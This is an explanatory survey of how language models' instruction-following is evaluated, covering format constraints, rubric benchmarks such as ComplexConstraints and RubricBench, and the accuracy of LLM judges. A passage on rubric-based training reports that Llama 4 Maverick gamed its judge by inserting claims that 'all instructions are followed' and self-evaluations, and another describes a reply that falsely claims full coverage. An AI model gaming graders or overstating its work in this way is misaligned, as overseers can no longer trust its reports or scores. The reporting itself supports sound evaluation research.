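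Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of a reference reply. Each sentence in a collapsed reply is usually accurate and clear. A judge that sees only the 55 words about vaccines has no evidence that the same model could have written 402, so it must compare the reply with a general idea of a good answer. When graded alone, Llama's unrestricted replies averaged 8.54 out of 10, and its restricted ones scored between 7.94 and 8.54, depending on the ban.

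Part of the gap comes from asking the judge different questions. For single replies, the score averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and a short reply can do well on clarity. For pairs, the 23.4% refers to comprehensiveness alone. The pairwise prompt also told the judge to "be discriminating, use the full scale" and to reward structured explanation, among other things, which is harder to provide under a ban on lists. The sevenfold difference therefore overstates the effect of pairing alone. No one has yet run a clean test, which would ask the same question both times and change only the number of replies shown.

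Pairwise comparison can also make a judge easier to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the reply that a judge had liked less and rewrote it to sound more confident, more wordy or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the replies separately. When two replies followed the same instructions equally well, the judges, four open models, declared a tie in at most 7% of pairwise comparisons, but gave equal scores in at least 85% of cases when scoring separately.

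Wordiness is a particular problem here because the unrestricted reply is nearly always longer. A small advantage in every pair can also produce a near-unanimous vote, so the 97.5% win rate of Llama's unrestricted replies is weak evidence of how much better they were. The raters' marks and the claim counts are better guides to the size of the loss. It makes sense for an evaluator to use pairs to find out whether a rule makes replies worse, and then to check which facts or steps have disappeared. For the parent's dinner plan, that would mean requesting the plan with and without the 120-word limit and looking for missing cooking times or advice about the child.

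### When the rule is a file format

Banning commas is an artificial rule, but software often needs replies in a format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data so that another program can read it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured what such requests cost in ten models, using JSON and three other formats. They define the format tax as

$$\text{format tax} = \text{score}_{\text{free}} - \text{score}_{\text{formatted}},$$

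where the score is accuracy on reasoning questions or a judge's mark for writing.

The loss of accuracy could come from the request itself, which gives the model something to handle besides the question. It could also come from the decoder, the part of the system that picks each next piece of text. Developers can set the decoder to block anything that would break the format, and earlier research had mostly looked for the problem there. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without blocking. In six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. A statistically significant effect appeared in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them it was already present without blocking.

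The pattern resembles that of the comma ban. Most formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most. The same remedy also worked, in that when a model answered freely and converted its answer to the format in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. This result supports the planning account better than the comma study's rewriting test does, because it is based on correct answers instead of word counts. The remedy requires a second call to the model but no extra user turn, since an app can run both steps before showing anything.

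The two studies seem to disagree about closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained one to three points on average when the prompt requested a format. (With blocking, however, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths in the XML format, where it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints.") In the comma study, the closed GPT-4o-mini lost 31% of its comprehensiveness.

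Age explains some of this, because GPT-4o-mini is from 2024, and the oldest closed model in Lee and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 nano, also lost 5.2 points. But the studies also measure different things. A model can drop half an explanation and still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test. Lee and colleagues included a writing test, but GPT-5 nano was the only closed model in it. Its mark fell by 4.8 points when it had to write in LaTeX, a format for typeset documents, and by 7.9 when it reasoned first. The better results for newer closed models are therefore about correct answers. Neither study shows whether those models would still explain vaccines fully without the word "the".

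A demanding format can also make answers less accurate. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 hard maths problems and a JSON template with many fields to fill in. Its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because it ran out of output space before finishing. With four times the space, it reached 84.0%. A template with a single field for the reasoning did not reduce its accuracy, which fits Lee and colleagues' result with simple templates. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loss at first, but two later reruns with the long template gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's servers. That may be right, but the original result is now less secure. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

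In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on stronger models that is closest to the comma ban. They took problems that a model had already solved and added five rules that its correct solution already met, on things such as length or method. In principle, the model could meet every rule by repeating that solution. With the rules added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of these problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.4% and GPT-4.1 mini 76.3%.

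Some of that loss would happen without the rules, because a model can fail a problem it solved the first time. When Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems at greater length without adding rules, six smaller models still solved 93% to 98% of the problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7% of its successes on maths with the rules, so there is little sign that they hurt its accuracy there. It kept 85.0% on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but the study has no such control for those. The study also measures only whether answers are correct, so it wouldn't detect a thinner explanation or less variety across answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models give a narrower range of answers to open requests, such as naming a city, when they have to put the answer in a structured format.

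### Departing from a habit

Models often follow a format rule without changing anything, because they would have written that way anyway. A ban on lists, for example, requires a change only from a model that was going to write a list. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by first recording how each model answers a question with no format rules. A rule counts as a correction if that answer breaks it. The benchmark has 5,000 prompts, each with three format rules, built from 910 questions.

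It reports two scores. TCPR, the three-constraint pass rate, is the all-or-nothing score for the three rules. EMCR, the multi-constraint correction rate, looks only at corrections and asks whether they hold up whenever the same question comes with a different mix of rules. Suppose a model normally answers a question with a bullet list, no headings and a closing offer of further help. It then gets three versions of the prompt:

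| Version | No bullet list | Use headings | No closing offer | Rules it would keep anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | none |
| 2 | pass | fail | not requested | one, pass |
| 3 | pass | not requested | not requested | two, pass |

The model keeps every rule in versions 1 and 3, so its TCPR is 67%. For EMCR, the corrections are grouped into sets of one, two and three. A set counts if its members appear together in at least one version and between them cover at least two. It succeeds only if every member passes everywhere it appears. Among single corrections, the list ban succeeds and the headings fail, which gives 1/2. (The closing offer appears only once, so it doesn't count alone.) Among the three pairs, only the one without headings succeeds, and the set of all three fails. If $R_K$ is the success rate for sets of $K$ corrections, then

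$$\text{EMCR}=\frac{R_1+R_2+R_3}{3}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+0\right)\approx 28\%.$$

The missed heading spoils one of the three versions, which lowers TCPR from 100% to 67%. It also spoils four of the six sets, which lowers EMCR from 100% to 28%. The ten models that Gao and colleagues tested, all with a reasoning step, scored as follows:

| Model | TCPR | EMCR |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8 | 64.7 |
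| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.8 | 60.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8 | 40.1 |

These figures are lower than a typical user would see, because Gao and colleagues discarded the easiest prompts. EMCR also tests each model somewhat differently, since each model's own habits determine which rules count.

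Models' formatting habits explain little of the low EMCR scores. When Qwen3.6-27B received the rules one at a time, it followed 86.8% of those that went against its usual format and 91.3% of the others. With three rules in one prompt, the figures were 84.1% and 87.3%. EMCR falls mostly because it requires success everywhere, and any all-or-nothing score drops as rules are added.

*ReFormBench* doesn't check content quality, so a model could earn a high score with replies like the 55 words on vaccines. In one of its experiments, Gao and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's TCPR from 52.8% to 65.2%, and its EMCR from 40.3% to 46.1%, by adding general advice to every prompt. The advice was to identify the rules, plan a minimal structure, avoid unrequested content and check the reply before answering. A model that follows this advice may well obey more rules by writing less. Since the benchmark records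 each model's unrestricted answer, evaluators could count how many of that answer's claims also appear in the restricted reply, provided they collected a second unrestricted answer for comparison.

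## ComplexConstraints: putting the user's intent into the rubric

Counting the claims that survive a format rule requires a second reply for comparison. A rubric needs only one, because its author lists in advance what a good reply must do. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions about the reply. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative. Each review must start with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and the reply must end with a two-sentence summary. Experts split this instruction into eight questions. A program could check whether each review starts correctly, but not whether the summary captures the main points.

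If $m_i$ is the number of questions for instruction $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer to question $j$ is yes and 0 when it is no, the score is

$$\text{DRFR}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

DRFR (decomposed requirements following ratio) is the pooled form of the per-item score. If one of the ten hotel reviews is two sentences long, the answer to the question about review length is no, and an otherwise perfect reply scores 7 out of 8.

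Splitting the instruction into questions also helps graders agree. Three experts graded five models' replies to 50 instructions, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues measured the experts' agreement on which of two replies was better, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.28 with the marks and 0.53 with the questions, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. Some of the improvement may come from the order, since the experts already knew the replies when they reached the questions.

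About half of the instructions came from an older collection, including one for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. The third evaluation question for that instruction was whether the questionnaire would be helpful to the guests, and Qin and colleagues found it hard to establish what "helpful" means. They wrote the harder half of the benchmark to avoid such questions, and they acknowledge that their evaluation is mostly about explicit intentions. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, allowed only explicit requirements, and its annotators checked whether the instruction stated each one. Under that condition, a plan for a week of dinners would still pass if it listed seven kinds of toast.

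### Prompts and rubrics from the same writer

Graders usually have to guess what a user wanted, because someone else wrote the prompt. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having the same person write both the prompt and its rubric of up to 20 criteria. The team, mostly at Meta, hired the writers through Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations in three settings: all the requirements are in a single message, some carry over from earlier messages, or they are in a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot.

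A language model judges every criterion, and a reply passes only if it meets them all. These were the first scores for the two best models:

| Setting | Conversations | Criteria per conversation | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| Earlier messages | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Average of the three | | | 77.9 | 74.7 |

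Both models did much worse on conversations with earlier messages than on single messages, even though those conversations have the fewest criteria. Surge AI (2025) gives an example of why longer conversations are harder. The system prompt describes a fitness coach called Jack, who puts safety first and never uses exclamation marks. A user mentions a torn knee ligament and then, in the next message, asks for an exercise and meal plan to look "ripped" at a wedding in two months. The second message doesn't mention the knee, but a plan full of squats would be a bad answer.

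The knee is at least mentioned somewhere in the conversation. *AdvancedIF* avoids prompts with ambiguous intentions, so it mostly tests whether a model can keep track of stated requirements, and much less whether it can work out unstated ones. It also includes only prompts on which a model had failed, so scores are lower than they would be in everyday use.

By June 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 had scored 85.0%, the higher of the two results listed by LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores. Surge AI now thinks models have largely mastered the benchmark's simple, explicit requirements, but a model with that score still breaks at least one requirement in about one conversation in seven.

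### How an author writes a criterion

ComplexConstraints includes requirements that the user never states. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, all at Surge AI, 2026) introduced it with 75 public prompts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. The prompts resemble office work. In one, which has 33 criteria, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID, and the model must write a calm memo without naming them, list their close contacts, revise the shooting schedule and write to the company that insures the film's completion.

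ComplexConstraints labels each criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. In the parent's dinner prompt, the 120-word limit would be explicit and objective, and the friendly tone explicit and subjective. "No dinner appears twice" would be implicit and objective, while "a four-year-old would probably eat these" would be implicit and subjective. Surge AI's own example of an implicit requirement is about a restaurant rota. If some employees' religion forbids pork, the manager shouldn't have to add that they can't be assigned to prepare it.

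An author goes through four steps:

1. Read several models' replies to the prompt, then restate in plain words what the user wants and why.
2. Draft a criterion from that restatement.
3. Grade a reference reply by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, look for an ambiguity in the wording and fix it.
4. Edit the reply so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the judge's verdict flips too.

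The first step, asking why the user wrote the message, is meant to catch overly literal readings. Suppose a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A criterion based only on "improve my Spanish" would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. An author who takes the first step will notice that the user already reads about economics in Spanish, and will write a criterion that requires help at that level.

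The last two steps are about the judge. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed a poem for the words "his heart". Both words start with the same letter, but "his" is unstressed, so few readers would hear alliteration. The author rewrote the criterion to forbid repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then agreed with the author both when a poem should pass and when it should fail. To test the second case, an author might change the phrase to "his heavy heart", which should fail.

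The fourth step matters because a judge that approves everything will match the author's verdict on any good reply. In the dinner plan, the author could delete the line about keeping the chilli sauce on the side. If the judge still passes the noodles as suitable for a small child, the criterion isn't working. This tests only whether the judge applies the criterion correctly, and none of the four steps tests whether a real user would have wanted it.

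### The smallest meaningful unit

Rubric authors usually learn that each criterion should test one thing. Mehta and colleagues think this advice does harm when people take it literally, and aim for the smallest unit that still means something to the user. Another of their prompts shows why. A team of six has £3,000 to furnish an office, and the model must write an email to the boss with prices and a total. Suppose the reply gives a total of £2,900, but the listed prices add up to £3,400. An author could split the requirement into four criteria:

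| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The email states a total | pass |
| The total is in pounds | pass |
| The total is no more than £3,000 | pass |
| The total matches the listed prices | fail |

The reply gets three quarters of the marks even though its email would lead the boss to overspend by £400. If a single criterion required the prices to add up to the stated total and stay within the budget, the reply would get no marks, which better reflects how useful the email is.

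With a perfect judge, the split doesn't change the all-or-nothing score, because the email fails either way. But it changes the per-item score, and it matters most in training, where a model can earn a steady reward for totals that look right. With an imperfect judge, the extra criteria also add chances for a wrong verdict.

Criteria can also be too broad. "The budget is handled well" leaves the judge to decide how serious a £400 error is. Mehta and colleagues split criteria that a judge can't grade reliably, and they include the correct answer in factual ones so that the judge only has to compare the response with it.

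### From 40% to 74% in half a year

In early June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, and two models, Amazon's Nova 2 Pro and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, never did. The top of Surge AI's public leaderboard looks very different in late 2026:

| June 2026 | Score | Late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7 | Gemini 4 Neon | 72.9 |
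| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.9 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 36.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.9 | Gemini 4 Argon | 70.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.1 |

Each prompt counts for 1.3 points, so fewer than three prompts separate first place from sixth, and the order of these six models means little. The rise since June is far too large to be due to chance. Some of it could come from training on similar data or on the benchmark itself, whose prompts and criteria are public, but the leaderboard can't show how much.

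It also doesn't show how badly the failed replies fail. Nanonets' *Complex Constraints*, a page about the software company's own system, gives both scores. The system met 90.0% of the individual criteria and passed 45.0% of the prompts. All the misses were in the other 55% of prompts, so the failed replies missed, on average, roughly 18% of their criteria, or about four of 21. If the misses had been spread evenly over all the prompts, far fewer replies would have passed. A user of that system would therefore usually get either a clean reply or one that needs several corrections.

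### What a small model learned

Mehta and colleagues also wrote 1,000 prompts, using about 900 to train the small Qwen3-4B and the rest to test it. The reward was the share of criteria that GPT-5 mini judged a reply to have met. On the test prompts, the model's per-item score rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times its size scored 73.9% without this training.

In an example from Surge AI, the untrained model was given a restaurant rota with limited staff and wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. The trained model filled in the rota and flagged only the shifts that no arrangement could cover. A manager would prefer the second reply, but one example can't show how typical the difference is.

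The 15.5-point gain shows that a model can learn to satisfy the rubrics, but not that the rubrics describe what users want. A model could probably learn to satisfy a rubric full of bad criteria too. The same authors wrote the training and test prompts, so the model could have learned their preferences. It could also have learned the kind of wording that the judge scores highly.

Gains on other tests are better evidence. On *AdvancedIF*, the trained model's all-or-nothing score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. Mehta and colleagues describe that benchmark as independently developed, with different rubric authors, but Surge AI provided the writers for both, so the writers may share habits about what a good reply looks like. MultiChallenge, a set of long conversations from another group, is a more independent test. The model's score there rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, and its score on the part that tests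 whether a model keeps following early instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Because the training prompts were all single messages, these gains suggest that the model learned something general about keeping track of many requirements.

That is a useful skill, but it isn't the same as understanding intent. Isolating the effect of the implicit criteria would require training one model on the full rubrics and another on only the explicit criteria, then asking users which model's replies they prefer. Mehta and colleagues do not establish which of their design decisions caused the gains. They also trained only once, so the exact figures could change in a second run. They inspected a sample of replies from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality.

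Such a decline is a real risk when a rubric supplies the reward. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics and raised its *AdvancedIF* score from 51.4% to 58.1%, but in early runs the model misled the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies. In one test prompt, a teacher wanted number jokes for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the model explained which requirements it met, then it repeated the whole set with revisions. The researchers fixed this with two extra criteria, one against self-evaluation and other clutter, the other against replies that are cut off. A teacher wouldn't think to ask for either, so these criteria are also implicit, and the researchers added them only after seeing the problem.

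The two teams also chose different rewards. In He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding only replies that met every criterion led to a score of 58.1%, against 53.6% for rewarding the share of criteria met. Mehta and colleagues rewarded the share of criteria met. With about 20 criteria per prompt, a small model would rarely meet them all, so an all-or-nothing reward would give it almost nothing to learn from.

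### When a model writes the rubric

Expert rubrics are slow to write, so many developers have a language model write them instead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured what this loses. They collected 1,147 pairs of replies for which people had already chosen the better one. They favoured difficult pairs, such as those where the worse reply is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators then wrote a short rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six criteria. Each judge had to pick the better reply without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human one. This is how often some of the judges chose correctly, in per cent:

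| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The seven judges in the comparison scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric. Guessing would give 50%.

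The models' rubrics mostly lacked the right criteria. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. The human rubrics had four to six criteria per prompt, while three of the methods wrote 13 to 15, so even a method that found every human criterion would usually have more than half of its own left unmatched. Some of the extra criteria may also be sensible.

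Zhang and colleagues believe that models check explicit instructions well but miss implicit ones. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them. Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a model to write rubrics for prompts like those in *AdvancedIF*, where most requirements are stated, and scored how well its rubrics matched experts' rubrics from 0 to 1, counting missed and superfluous criteria. The model scored 0.64 before training and 0.79 after. The best method in *RubricBench* scored 0.38 on a similar measure. The matching procedures differ, so the size of the gap isn't reliable, but a model should find it easier to list requirements that are already in the prompt.

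Matching criteria one by one is also a strict test, because two rubrics can contain different criteria and still rank replies in the same order. *Rubricon* (2026), a newer method for generating and refining rubrics, includes a test that scores the same replies with generated and expert rubrics and measures success by how similar the rankings are.

### Whose intent?

*RubricBench* treats its human rubrics as the standard, so its results depend on whether the annotators understood the users. They clearly did in one case, where a user wants a Java program that converts database queries from SQL to the format of another system, MongoDB, and handles "all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, and the human rubric requires the reply to say so and to define which queries the program supports. The model's rubric instead requires particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned,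 and it favours a reply that falsely claims to handle everything.

In a second, less clear case, a user writes only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without an interest rate. The human rubric requires the reply to ask for the rate and forbids a calculation based on a guess, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues count the human verdict as correct, so a reply that assumes 3% and works out the savings loses to one that only asks. But many users would be happy with the kind of safe guess that OpenAI's published rules favour, such as a figure at 3% with the assumption stated. Under the human rubric, these users need an extra turn to get a figure.

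The main weakness of putting intent into a rubric is that a writer's guess about the user becomes a criterion and is scored in the same way as a word limit. In *RubricBench*, two annotators write separate rubrics and a senior reviewer keeps only what they agree on. For ComplexConstraints, a second expert reviews each rubric and a senior reviewer settles disputes. These reviews remove eccentric guesses, but they can't remove a view that most annotators share and most users don't. *RubricBench* annotators write criteria without seeing any replies, to avoid bias, while ComplexConstraints rubric writers read several first. Reading replies helps writers notice misreadings they would otherwise miss, but it may also tilt the rubric towards mistakes that current models happen to make.

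Reporting explicit and implicit criteria separately would show whether a model that scores 70% ignores word limits or misjudges what users want. Readers could also discount the implicit score if those criteria seemed doubtful. ComplexConstraints labels its criteria as explicit or implicit, but Mehta and colleagues give only combined scores. The data card that Surge AI published with the benchmark lists columns for the prompts and criteria but not for the labels, so an outsider would have to sort the 1,559 criteria again.

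Surge AI also has a conflict of interest, because it sells expert-written data. A benchmark that leading models fail is a good advertisement for that data, especially when the same paper shows that training on such data raises scores. That is a reason to read the criteria closely, which anyone can do, but it doesn't make them wrong. *RubricBench*, an independent study by researchers at universities and Tencent, also found that human criteria make judges much more accurate.

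The results suggest that a useful rubric doesn't have to be long or expensive. Two human criteria gave Gemini 3 Flash most of the benefit of a full rubric. Someone testing a meal-planning app could start with the complaints parents have already sent in and write a criterion for each of the most common ones. One might be that the app shouldn't suggest only toast for dinner. These criteria would at least come from users.

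## RubricEval: how often the grading model is right

Even criteria that come from users are useful only if the judge applies them correctly. A rubric score is made up of yes-or-no verdicts, and the all-or-nothing version is especially sensitive to wrong ones. Suppose a reply meets all 21 criteria of a typical ComplexConstraints prompt, and the judge gets each verdict right with probability $a$, independently of the others. The reply then passes with probability $a^{21}$, which is 81% for a judge that is right 99% of the time but only 34% for one that is right 95% of the time. A single error can also let through a reply that breaks one rule, if the judge overlooks that violation. The best model's 73.7% on ComplexConstraints suggests that the judge wrongly fails fewer than 2% of the criteria that replies meet, but we can't tell from this score how many violations the judge misses.

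### Plain answers and polished ones

Early tests of judges compared their preferences with those of people, but people often disagreed about which of two replies was better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test meant to have clear right answers. In each of its 419 pairs, one reply follows the instruction better than the other. In 319 of them, the worse reply is meant to mislead the judge, usually by looking more polished. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The better reply is "96", and the other explains the general formula clearly but never gives the number.

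Experts agreed with one another on 95% of a sample of these misleading pairs. The best judge based on GPT-4 chose correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges based on ChatGPT did about as well as guessing or worse, partly because Zeng and colleagues had discarded the pairs that ChatGPT mostly got right. Asking GPT-4 to explain itself before choosing lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the explanations often favoured the more polished reply.

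### Labels from six models

A rubric gives the judge a narrower question, such as whether an email states a total, which should leave less room for polish to sway the answer. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 verdicts of this kind. They took instructions and criteria from existing benchmarks, including InFoBench and AdvancedIF, and had nine small and mid-sized open models write the replies. They left the replies unedited, so the mistakes in them are ones that models really make. The verdicts cover four kinds of instruction:

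- constrained: one message with several requirements (684 verdicts)
- compositional: requirements that depend on one another, such as "if the guest is vegetarian, suggest another starter" (240)
- multi-turn: requirements spread over a conversation (1,094)
- system: standing instructions for a chatbot (1,468)

To score a judge, the researchers needed to know the right verdict in each case. Having people label everything would have been slow, so they used other models:

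1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) grade each reply against its whole rubric at once. If all four agree on a criterion, the researchers drop it.
2. The same four models grade each disputed criterion again, this time separately and with reasons. If they now agree, the verdict joins the easy set (2,034 verdicts).
3. If they still disagree, two stronger reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons and each decide. If these two arbiters agree, the verdict joins the hard set (1,452 verdicts). Otherwise the researchers discard it.

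A criterion might be that a four-year-old could eat every dinner in the parent's plan. On first reading, one judge fails the noodles because of the chilli sauce and three pass them. On a second reading, all four take into account the advice to keep the sauce on the side and agree, so the verdict goes into the easy set. These items are only relatively easy, because every item in RubricEval divided the judges at least once. Only about one in six of the 20,685 criteria from the source benchmarks ended up in the test.

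Two people then labelled a random sample of 160 items and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts matched the models' labels 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

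Here chance would give about 50%, so the most that real agreement could add was 50 points, and it added 35.

The two people rejected 24 of the 160 labels, so a judge that always agreed with them would score only about 85% on RubricEval. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be between about 79% and 91%. Pan and colleagues still conclude that the labels can stand in for human judgement.

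Pan and colleagues used a separate set of 506 human-labelled items to help choose this procedure. When the four judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, o3 alone 79.9%, and the arbitration procedure 85.4%. The 96.6% may be slightly too high, because GPT-4.1 had edited half of the replies to reverse the correct verdict, and a deliberate edit may be easier to spot than a natural mistake.

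### Close to guessing on the hard set

Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages how often a judge passes replies that meet the criterion and how often it fails replies that don't. A judge that passed everything would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%, the same as guessing.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Part in the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | not reported | 84.8 | arbiter |
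| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.0 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 79.9 | none |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 73.6 | arbiter |
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 72.3 | none |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 63.1 | one of the four judges |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 55.7 | one of the four judges |

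GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 55.97% on the hard set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, neither much better than guessing. Because the hard set contains only items that the four labelling judges disputed twice, these scores don't measure how often the models are wrong across all criteria. When four judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one and at most three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such items must be between 25% and 75%, however good they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those four judges, so its low score is partly a result of how the researchers chose the items.

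In contrast, the selection favoured o3, because an item entered the hard set only if o3, as arbiter, had supported the final label. Its 84.8% therefore mostly measures how often it repeats its verdict without seeing the other judges' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is better evidence of what a strong judge can do, since that model took no part in the labelling. That score is also close to the highest that labels of this quality allow.

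A later benchmark is a better guide to the error rate on more ordinary criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label all 2,458 verdicts and didn't select items on which judges disagreed. The criteria apply to long research reports and to records of AI agents' coding work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records. The human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as trained people. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a company grading its own chatbot may not screen its criteria as carefully.

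Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes a judge accepts partial evidence. For example, it might pass "a cooking time in each row" when one of seven rows has none. Sometimes it adds its own requirement, and might fail a nut-free plan because the plan isn't labelled nut-free. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on the coding records and too lenient on the reports, so a judge's strictness can change with the material.

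### One criterion at a time, with reasons

The way a judge receives its task also matters. Pan and colleagues had two models grade part of RubricEval in four ways. The models saw either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, and they gave either a bare verdict or their reasons first. Balanced accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdict only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
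| Whole rubric, reasons first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion, reasons first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Each change helped both models, and together the changes added 16 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 19 for GPT-4.1. But the test is biased in favour of GPT-4.1, which helped to label the easy set by grading the criteria separately and with reasons. An item entered that set only if GPT-4.1's grade matched the label, so its 95.7% on the easy items with the same method is largely agreement with itself. Qwen2.5-32B was not used in the labelling, so its gains are more trustworthy.

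Giving reasons made GPT-4 less accurate on LLMBar. RubricEval most likely got a different result because it asks the judge a different kind of question. Explaining why one reply is better can lead a judge to reward polish, but to explain whether the listed prices match the total, it has to add them up. The models also improved in the about two years between the tests.

Grading each criterion separately requires 21 calls to the judge for a rubric with 21 criteria. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on the material. Peng and colleagues found that grading several criteria per call made little difference on research reports. On the coding records, which are about seven times as long, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Chatbot replies are usually shorter than either, so the large gains from separate grading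 in RubricEval may partly reflect its selection of items on which judges had disagreed when they graded whole rubrics.

A cheaper way to use extra calls is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Peng and colleagues' tests, nearly all the benefit came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

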